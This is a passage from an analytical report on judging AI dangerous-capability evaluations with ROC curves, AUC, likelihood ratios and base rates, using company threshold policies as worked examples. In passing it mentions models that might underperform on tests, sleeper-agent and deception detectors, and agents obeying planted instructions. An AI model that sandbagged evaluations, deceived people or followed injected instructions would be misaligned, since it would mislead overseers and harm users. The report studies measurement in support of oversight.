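| 60% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| 30% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
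| 10% | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve plots the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, with straight lines joining the four points. A perfect test's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top. A test that can't tell dangerous models from safe ones stays on the diagonal, because it flags the same share of both. Evaluator A, who gave every model 25%, can only flag every model or none, so A's curve is the diagonal.

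The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. We can therefore calculate it by comparing each dangerous model with each safe one, which means 75 pairs for five dangerous and fifteen safe models.

- Each of the four dangerous models in the high group outranks the 14 safe models in the lower groups and ties with one. That gives 4 × 14.5 = 58.
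- The dangerous model in the middle group outranks ten safe models, ties with four and loses to one, which gives 12.

The total is 70 of 75, or 0.93. A's pairs are all ties, so A's AUC is 0.5. By the same count, the Canberra forecasts have an AUC of 0.82. Psychologists run this pairwise comparison as an experiment, in which a person sees two cases, one of each kind, and has to say which is which.

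Evaluator C, who rated the same three groups at 1%, 2% and 5%, has the same curve as B. Flagging at 5% catches the same models for C as flagging at 60% does for B, and the lower thresholds match in the same way. Changing the ratings doesn't change the curve as long as the models stay in the same order. *Forecast verification* describes the curve as a measure of potential usefulness because the forecasts may still need to be calibrated before anyone can use them.

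The AUC also avoids the two weaknesses of Murphy's resolution term. Swapping B's high and low labels would cut the AUC from 0.93 to 5/75, or 0.07, and adding the 180 safe models doesn't change the curve.

If B reported only "flag" or "pass", readers would have a single point, (0.067, 0.80), and have to guess the rest of the curve. Straight lines from that point to the two corners give an AUC of 0.87. Mason shows another method, which assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of case, and gives an AUC of about 0.95. Mason found that bell curves fit many kinds of weather forecast well, but an evaluator would need results at several thresholds to know whether they fit AI models.

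### Choosing a threshold by its costs

The curve lists the available trade-offs, and an evaluator needs costs to choose among them. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm (unnecessary safeguards on a safe model) and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. With base rate $b$, the expected cost per model is

$$b\,(1-\text{sensitivity})\,C_M + (1-b)\,(\text{false alarm rate})\,C_F$$

Moving along the curve to a lower threshold is worthwhile as long as the gain in sensitivity pays for the extra false alarms. The best point is therefore where the slope of the curve falls to

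$$\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) derives the same condition for smooth curves. On a curve made of straight segments, the best point is the corner where the slope drops from above the target to below it. B's first segment has a slope of 0.80/0.067 = 12, its second 0.20/0.267 = 0.75, and its last 0.

If the base rate is 25% and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the target slope is 3, which lies between 12 and 0.75, so B should flag at 60%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the target slope is 3/99, or about 0.03, and B should flag at 30%. Adding up the weighted errors confirms both answers.

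| Flag models rated at least | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, a miss costing 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (flag none) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 495 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 30% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Lowering the threshold from 60% to 30% prevents one miss and adds four false alarms, so the lower threshold is better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. B's developer therefore doesn't need to know whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad. This helps because such ratios are, according to Hand, extremely difficult to determine even in financial services, let alone medicine.

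The best threshold also depends on the base rate. Adding the 180 safe models leaves the curve unchanged, but if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the target slope rises from 3 to 39. That is steeper than any part of B's curve, so the best policy is to flag nothing. Switching to the 30% threshold now makes sense only if a miss is at least 52 times as bad as a false alarm.

#### The same rule for probabilities

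If the stated probabilities are calibrated, the evaluator can skip the curve. Flagging a model with risk $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and passing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

The cut-off is a 50% risk if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. B's relabelled groups have risks of 0%, 20% and 80%, so the rule flags only the high group in the first case and both the middle and high groups in the second. Using the slopes gives the same result.

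Meteorologists often write this rule as $C/L$, where $C$ is the cost of precautions and $L$ is the loss if the event happens without them. The two versions agree because a false alarm wastes $C$, and a miss costs only $L - C$ more than a hit, since the precautions would have cost $C$ anyway.

The rule goes wrong if the probabilities aren't calibrated. B's original labels put the low group at 10%, so a developer with a 1% cut-off would flag all 20 models, with 15 false alarms instead of 5. C's labels never exceed 5%, so a developer with a 50% cut-off would flag none and miss all five dangerous models. C's miscalibration causes these misses but doesn't affect the AUC. A developer who has the ROC curve can find the right threshold on either scale. The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)* describes this use for its long-range forecasts, where the curve helps users pick the probability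 at which to act.

### Objections to the area under the curve

The AUC combines all thresholds, but a developer eventually uses only one. Hand points out that the AUC equals the average sensitivity when every false alarm rate is equally likely. For B, 0.67 of the 0.93 area lies at false alarm rates above one third. B already catches every dangerous model at that rate, so there is no reason to lower the threshold further.

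Averaging over thresholds makes more sense before anyone knows which threshold will be used. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, accept it in that situation but warn that the resulting ranking may not hold at the threshold people end up using. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, makes the AUC its main measure on similar grounds. It examines how much information about lying a model's internal states contain, and leaves the strict false alarm limits of a working detector to later research.

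The average can also rank two tests in the wrong order. Suppose test D scores 60% of dangerous models above every safe model but can't tell the rest from safe ones. Test E's ROC curve rises in a straight line from the bottom-left corner to a sensitivity of 95% at a false alarm rate of 30%, then runs straight to the top-right corner. E has the higher AUC, 0.825 against 0.80, but at a false alarm rate of 5%, D catches 62% of dangerous models and E catches only 16%. The two curves cross at a false alarm rate of about 22%.

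ROC curves often cross. Hand cites a 1998 comparison in which one method was best at every threshold on only one of ten data sets. People usually compare tests of similar quality, often small variations on each other, so it would be surprising if one were ahead at every threshold.

#### Does the AUC use a different ruler for each test?

Hand's main objection is that the AUC weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for different tests. The AUC can be rewritten as an average of the loss at the best threshold, taken over a range of beliefs about how serious one mistake is relative to the other. The weights in this average depend on the scores of the test being judged. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on how tall they are.

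After relabelling, half of B's 20 models have a risk of 0%, a quarter have 20% and a quarter have 80%. Under the cost rule, a risk of 0% corresponds to assuming that a false alarm does no harm, 20% to assuming that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 80% to assuming that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. B's AUC of 0.93 gives these assumptions weights of ½, ¼ and ¼. If B reports only flag or pass, its AUC is 0.87, with a weight of ¾ on a miss being 14 times as bad as a false alarm and ¼ on a false alarm being four times as bad as a miss. The two AUCs therefore rest on different assumptions about the harm from missing a dangerous model, even though that harm doesn't depend on how B reports its results.

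Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the inconsistency arises only if users always choose the best threshold for their costs, an assumption they consider too optimistic. They suppose that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and that all cost shares are equally likely. Expected loss then falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the weights are the same for every test. They also note that the AUC is coherent when interpreted as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly.

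Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, agree that the AUC validly measures how separable two classes are, but they object that cases seldom arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. A developer, for example, has one new model and must decide what to do with it.

Both sides seem right about different uses. The AUC measures how well an evaluation ranks risky models above safe ones, so it is the right measure of whether the evaluation separates them. But a developer choosing between two evaluations for a release decision should compare them at thresholds it might use, since it may debate its threshold for months rather than pick one at random.

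Hand's replacement, the H-measure, applies the same cost weights to every test and measures how much of the avoidable loss each test removes. The default weights in Hand and Anagnostopoulos are highest where a false alarm's share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss equals the base rate of dangerous models. If a quarter of models are dangerous, the weights are highest where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. Most people who worry about catastrophic misuse would want very different weights, which the method lets them supply.

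A simpler complaint is that a high AUC doesn't show whether the probabilities are right, as in C's case. Reporting calibration alongside it fixes this. *WOLF* (2025), which has language models play the bluffing game Werewolf, does this by giving a Brier score for the players' suspicions as well as ROC curves.

### Reporting the part of the curve that matters

Alignment researchers have had a similar argument, mostly about detectors of bad behaviour rather than capability tests. In a forum post titled *PSA*, Rozenshteyn responded to Anthropic's results on detecting "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden bad behaviour. The detectors had AUCs (which alignment researchers usually write as "AUROC") of 97% to 99%. These figures are too close together to show which detector is better. Rozenshteyn asked researchers to report sensitivity at false alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot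 the curve on logarithmic axes so that the low rates are visible. A commenter agreed that the field needed better standard measures and redrew the Anthropic plot that way.

Rozenshteyn's argument comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reveals a secret with certainty about one person in a thousand, and guesses for everyone else, is a serious breach, but its area under the ROC curve (AUC) is barely above 0.5.

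Two papers show how much the AUC can hide at low false alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can detect deception by AI agents. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines similar monitors for several kinds of event.

| What the detector looks for | AUC | Intended false alarm rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
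| Falsification by an agent (*AgentDecept*) | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification by an agent (*AgentDecept*) | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| Any of three kinds of deception (*AgentDecept*) | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |
| High-stakes requests (Gao) | 0.957 | 5% | 64.2% |
| Upcoming refusals (Gao) | 0.935 | 5% | 71.9% |
| An agent obeying planted instructions (Gao) | 0.922 | 5% | 0 of 38 cases |

The last row is the most striking, but it is based on slightly fewer cases than the minimum Gao had planned. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on new data, so even a threshold chosen from the right part of the curve may not produce the intended false alarm rate when applied to new data.

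A false alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn of a conversation but detections per whole run, so an honest run with many turns has many chances to set off an alarm. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate becomes 40% over ten independent chances. Likewise, if a developer ran ten independent capability tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and flagged any model that crossed the threshold on at least one, it would flag 40% of safe models.

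Low false alarm rates also require a lot of data to establish. Gao calculates that an evaluator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 cases and Rozenshteyn's 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. Researchers can collect that many conversations but not that many frontier models. With fifteen safe models, the lowest measurable false alarm rate above zero is one in fifteen, or 6.7%.

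#### Partial areas and precision-recall curves

A partial AUC averages sensitivity over a limited range of false alarm rates. Between 0 and 10%, test D's sensitivity averages 62% and test E's averages 16%, so the partial AUC ranks D above E, the reverse of the full AUC. Evaluators still have to choose the range, and should do so before seeing the results.

Precision-recall curves are another common suggestion when risky cases are rare. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is 1 minus the false alarm ratio. At B's 60% threshold, the 180 extra safe models cut precision from 80% to 24% but leave the ROC curve unchanged. The precision-recall curve therefore shows more clearly what share of flagged models is harmless.

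The area under the precision-recall curve is not generally a better measure than the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when positives are rare, though many researchers treat it as one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Swapping two neighbouring cases that are ranked in the wrong order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on how bad misses are relative to false alarms. If misses are much worse, the mistakes that matter most are dangerous cases with *low* scores, however rare such cases are. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that precision-recall curves are imprecise in small samples with few positives, a description that fits frontier models well.

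This also limits how far the advice for monitors applies to release decisions. A monitor that checks millions of actions needs a tiny false alarm rate, because otherwise people couldn't review all its alarms. A developer deciding on safeguards for a few models a year can tolerate more false alarms, but a miss may be catastrophic. For that developer, the false alarm rate at a high sensitivity, such as 95%, is more useful. To reach 95% sensitivity, E has to flag 30% of safe models and D has to flag 87.5%, even though D was far better at a false alarm rate of 5%.

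## What does a pass or a fail say about a frontier model?

Sensitivity and the false alarm rate describe how a test performs on many models already known to be dangerous or safe. A developer about to release a single model has the test result and wants to know how likely that model is to be dangerous.

A model fails a dangerous capability evaluation by succeeding at the dangerous tasks, so some writers confusingly say that it has passed. In this report, "fail" means that the test flagged the model as apparently dangerous, and "pass" means that it didn't.

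### Turning a result into odds

The likelihood ratio of a result is the chance of getting it from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one. The pass/flag test in the 20-model example flags 80% of dangerous models and 6.7% of safe ones, so a flag has a ratio of 0.80/0.067 = 12. The test passes 20% of dangerous models and 93% of safe ones, so a pass has a ratio of 0.20/0.93 = 0.21. The ratio multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous:

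$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

With five dangerous models and fifteen safe ones, the odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 3. A flag raises them to 4 to 1, or a risk of 80%, and a pass lowers them to 1 to 14, or about 7%. These figures match the rows of the original table, where four of the five flagged models were dangerous, as was one of the fifteen that passed. Doctors call them predictive values. Unlike likelihood ratios, they depend on the base rate.

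| Base rate | Odds before the test | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 80% | 7% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 98% | 46% |

The same pass is therefore less reassuring as dangerous capability becomes more common. At a base rate of 2%, a model that passes is almost certainly safe, but it was 98% likely to be safe before anyone tested it. At a base rate of 80%, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous by 34 percentage points, to 46%. A long record of correct passes from a time when hardly any models were dangerous is weak evidence that the next pass can be trusted.

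This assumes that the test's two error rates stay the same, but they may change. A model far above the dangerous level should be easier to catch than one barely above it, so sensitivity could rise as models improve, unless they also start to underperform on tests.

The main way to make a pass more reassuring is to miss fewer dangerous models. The ratio for a pass can't be lower than the share of dangerous models that the test misses, so even if the example test never flagged a safe model, a pass would only divide the odds of danger by five. For a single pass to bring a risk of 80% below 5%, the example test would have to catch almost 99% of dangerous models with its false alarm rate unchanged. If the risk started at 25%, it would need to catch just over 85%.

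A bare pass also doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold. Evaluator B's high, middle and low groups have likelihood ratios of 12, 0.75 and 0, which are the slopes of the three segments of B's ROC curve. If B reports only "flag" or "pass", the middle and low groups merge into a single group with a ratio of 0.21. Among the 20 models, each one that passed would then be assigned a 7% risk of being dangerous, although the rate was one in five in the middle group and zero in the low group.

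The base rate for a new model depends on which earlier models the evaluator chooses to compare it with. OpenAI had already rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cyber capability. An evaluator who started from that rating would have given Astra a much higher initial probability of being Critical than one who averaged over all language models.

### How companies use thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, states its thresholds in words. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, but they define the capability rather than a test score. Models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's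 research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Its first policy was more mechanical. According to GovAI, that policy required safeguards for each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

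OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability is also defined in words rather than numbers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

A developer still has to decide which test results count as crossing these lines. Companies have used rule-out tests and safety margins, and have turned on safeguards because they couldn't rule out a capability. Using any of these approaches amounts to choosing a point on a ROC curve.

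#### Rule-out tests

A pass on a rule-out test is supposed to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, quotes Anthropic on challenges in which a model must exploit software flaws. Anthropic argued that consistent success in these challenges was "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help with cyber operations, so a model without these skills was unlikely to be dangerous.

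If every dangerous model can solve the challenges, sensitivity is 1 and a pass rules out danger completely, even if many safe models can solve them too. Such a test is at the top of the ROC curve, possibly far to the right.

The argument works only if the premise has very few exceptions. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models don't solve the challenges, perhaps because evaluators gave them poor tools, and that half of safe models do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The probability that a model that passes is dangerous is 3% if the base rate is 25%, but 29% if the base rate is 80%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, so it justifies little more than further testing.

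#### Safety margins

A developer can also set the threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests should give a warning while the model was still a sixfold scale-up short of that level. Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025, used "alert thresholds" below its critical levels for a similar purpose. Evaluators can build a margin into the task itself by leaving out a difficult step, since a model that fails the easier version shouldn't be able to complete the real one.

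Any such margin moves the test up and to the right along its ROC curve. When B lowers the threshold from 60% to 30%, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 0.21 to 0, but the ratio for a flag also falls, from 12 to 3, and half of the flagged models are then safe.

A developer can't know how much protection a margin gives without knowing how quickly scores and capabilities rise with scale. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. Its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

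#### Safeguards without proof

OpenAI took its August precautions for Astra more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had Critical capability. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2025, when it said Claude Opus 4 *might* have dangerous biological capabilities and required strong safeguards for the model.

This policy requires developers to show that a model is safe. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then under the cost rule a developer should add safeguards whenever the risk is above 1%. A pass on the example test can bring the risk below 1% only if the base rate of dangerous models is under 4.5%. Above that base rate, a developer who applies the rule consistently will add safeguards whatever the result, which corresponds to the top-right corner of the ROC curve.

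Anthropic seems to have come close to this position on automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold, but added that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6, even though its policy required such an analysis only for models over the threshold.

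#### Does anyone publish the error rates?

No developer appears to publish a sensitivity or false alarm rate for its capability thresholds. Neither Anthropic's table of thresholds nor OpenAI's announcements about Astra include either rate. Anthropic could hardly give these rates for a threshold before deciding which evaluations determine whether a model has crossed it.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, so by its own judgement the August precautions correctly restricted a risky model. But we can't tell from one case how often the same caution would restrict a safe model.

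Companies do publish such rates for detectors that screen conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Judged against that classifier, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 78. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.22, about the same as a pass on the example test, because both miss roughly a fifth of what they look for. Anthropic could calculate these rates because it had many conversations to test and a stronger classifier to use as the reference standard, whereas evaluations of capability thresholds have neither a large number of cases nor a reference standard.

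### When any one of several tests can flag a model

Developers usually run several tests. Suppose a developer runs five, each with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and flags the model if any test is positive. If the tests' errors are independent, a dangerous model gets past all five with probability 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, and a safe model with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The combined sensitivity is therefore about 0.97 and the combined false alarm rate about 0.41.

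Requiring more than one flag gives other points on a ROC curve.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Any one of five | 0.97 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| At least two of five | 0.81 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.20 |
| At least three of five | 0.50 | 0.009 | 58 | 0.50 |

Five mediocre tests together make a good rule-out test under the any-one rule, but they flag two in five safe models. If at least two flags are required, they perform about as well as the example test.

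The any-one rule can flag a model even when its results as a whole lower its estimated risk. The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so a model with one flag and four passes has a combined ratio of 5 × 0.56⁴ = 0.48, which lowers its risk from 25% to 14%. A developer worried about missing a dangerous model may still be right to flag this one, but readers of its report would want to know how many of the five tests flagged the model.

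#### Why correlated tests gain less

These results depend on the tests making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that poor tools make every test miss the same 30% of dangerous models, and that each test catches 71% of the rest. Each test still has a sensitivity of 0.5, but the five together catch only 70% of dangerous models, and adding more tests would barely help. If the false alarms remain independent, the combined false alarm rate is still 0.41, and a pass on all five has a likelihood ratio of 0.51, hardly better than the 0.56 from a single test.

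Correlation between test results matters here when it appears among dangerous models or, separately, among safe ones. Correlation across all models isn't a problem in itself, because useful tests will tend to flag the same dangerous models.

Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's full ability, is a likely source of shared misses. Stein-Perlman says its causes include missing tools, models that give up early and wrongly formatted answers. Real users can often fix these problems. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation and raised performance on one set from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, according to Stein-Perlman, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a group of AI research tasks in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in those of the independent evaluator METR, though Anthropic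 cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable.

The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, then about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would get credit 65% of the time. This applies the any-one rule within a task, and it likewise produces fewer misses but more false alarms.

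Tests that can go wrong for different reasons should add more evidence than further tests of the same kind. OpenAI combined benchmarks with expert-led work when it assessed Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

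Such demonstrations have a very high likelihood ratio, since a model without the ability could hardly produce a working attack. OpenAI still had to judge whether the successes covered enough systems to meet the "many" in its definition. If Astra had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence of safety, because the experts might have needed more time or better tools.

### Do companies explain why a score means "safe"?

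To estimate a likelihood ratio from a published score, an outsider needs some idea of how a dangerous model and a safe model would each score on the same test. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies rarely provide this information, or even say what result would change their minds.

In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they weren't there yet. But o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, and OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain why these results pointed to a model below the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area and published scores on six multiple-choice tests without any human comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less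 capable than Opus 4, but this did little to show that Sonnet 4 was safe, since Opus 4 might itself have been dangerous.

One commenter on the post thought Anthropic's high thresholds were defensible because current tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model can beat experts on them and be much less useful in practice. If that's right, as it may well be, plenty of safe models would score highly too, an expert-level score would have a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and the tests couldn't show that a model is dangerous. A developer who believes this about its tests should say so. The commenter also couldn't see why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

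Another commenter thought the tests instead understated what models can do, and reported that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown vulnerabilities with the right elicitation. Published scores alone aren't enough to tell which commenter is right.

OpenAI's handling of Astra answers part of the 2025 criticism. Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results would affect companies' decisions much, but the results for Astra, a leading model, delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI also described the evidence behind its conclusion. However, it was explaining why a model was flagged, and most of Stein-Perlman's examples are passes, where a missing explanation matters more.

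#### The wider field of safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found a related weakness. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only measure is a pass/fail rate, such as the share of prompts that got a harmful answer. Most of the 210 benchmarks measure behaviour, such as bias or compliance with harmful requests, so the findings apply only indirectly to capability thresholds.

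Such a rate counts every failure equally. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Yu and colleagues also object to calling the rates probabilities of unsafe behaviour, because the rates depend on which prompts the benchmark contains.

Base rates matter for requests as well as models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the model gives 20 harmful answers per million requests, and if one in 10,000 is dangerous, it gives two. Yu and colleagues show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk after accounting for prevalence.

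Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what each one measured and which claims that supports. Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) similarly says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations, so the claim is only as sound as those evaluations.

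Anthropic's advice defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be, rather than its specific capabilities. A good result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Two defences of current practice

A developer might reply that it doesn't need exact error rates, because precautions are a small burden compared with a catastrophe. If a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm, even a rough test is enough to justify safeguards, and waiting for better evidence could be a serious mistake.

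This is a good defence of OpenAI's decision in August, but the precautions it took after the Hugging Face break-in and the early Astra results had substantial drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. These drawbacks are small next to a catastrophic cyberattack, but they add up if a developer takes the same precautions with every model.

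More importantly, the argument only supports results that flag a model as dangerous. A developer who declares a model below a threshold, and so omits the stronger safeguards, is relying on the test to miss few dangerous models.

Developers can also reply that evaluations are only one input to a wider judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example for misalignment, which is a matter of behaviour. Its case that the risk is low rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' inclinations, the measures that would limit harm, and whether the company has considered the right threats.

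The reply is reasonable, since a developer should use everything it knows. But the other evidence has to be strong enough to lower the risk that remains after a pass. At a base rate of 80%, a pass on the example test leaves a 46% chance that the model is dangerous. To lower that to 5%, the other evidence would have to be about 16 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Outsiders can't check whether it is that strong if the developer cites a wider judgement without saying how much each part counts.

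Developers can't realistically publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic has instead started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such outsiders try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, which would at least force companies to state those claims.

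In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented", though it thought more analysis would help in places. A reviewer with access like METR's can find weak elicitation or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the scores. Measuring a test's sensitivity is harder, because it requires a set of models known to be dangerous.

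## How could discrimination be measured when few models are known to be dangerous?

Weather forecasters can check their rain forecasts against a gauge, and a forecaster who works every day can check thousands within a decade. The forecasts also don't change the outcome, since carrying an umbrella in response doesn't affect whether it rains.

AI evaluators have none of these advantages. Catastrophes are so rare that almost every model would count as safe if "dangerous" meant having already caused one. A flagged model gets safeguards, which may prevent the harm it was flagged for. If the developer withholds the model, nobody finds out what it would have done in public use.

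Medical researchers face versions of all these problems. They check a new test by comparing its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, which they treat as the truth about who has the disease. A gold standard is a reference standard that is always right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on what to do when researchers have no gold standard or can't apply it to everyone.

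### Four problems from medical testing

#### An imperfect reference standard

Suppose that a panel of experts labels the 20 models in our example correctly, except that it calls one of the five dangerous models safe. If the pass/flag test had flagged that model, the test would now seem to catch three of four dangerous models and to flag two of 16 safe ones. Its measured sensitivity would drop from 0.80 to 0.75, and its measured false alarm rate would nearly double, from 0.067 to 0.125.

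If the panel instead overlooks the one dangerous model that the test also missed, only the four models that the test caught are counted as dangerous, and the test's measured sensitivity rises to 1. Shared mistakes therefore make a test look better than it is. This is a serious worry for AI models because the experts and the test may both rely on the same weak elicitation.

Radiologists faced this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that compared chest scans with a single PCR test and found that the scans had a sensitivity of 97% and a false alarm rate of 75%. But PCR tests can miss early infections, so some of the patients counted as false alarms may have been infected.

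For AI models, "safe" labels are more doubtful than "dangerous" ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a task might succeed with better tools or further training, and no principled method shows when evaluators have found everything the model can do.

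This is probably too strict for models far below a threshold. It also matters less for misuse than for models that act on their own, because a misuse label only has to cover what attackers could get the model to do. Evaluators who can retrain the model and use versions without safety training may be able to draw out more than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but point out that evaluators lose this advantage if attackers obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

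#### Partial verification

Doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in five.

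Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the patients who didn't have biopsies resemble those who did and had the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Its false alarm rate would improve, falling from 42% to 9%.

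A developer has more reason to investigate a model that a capability test flags as dangerous than one it clears. If nobody closely examines the cleared models, few of the test's misses will be found, and its record will look excellent.

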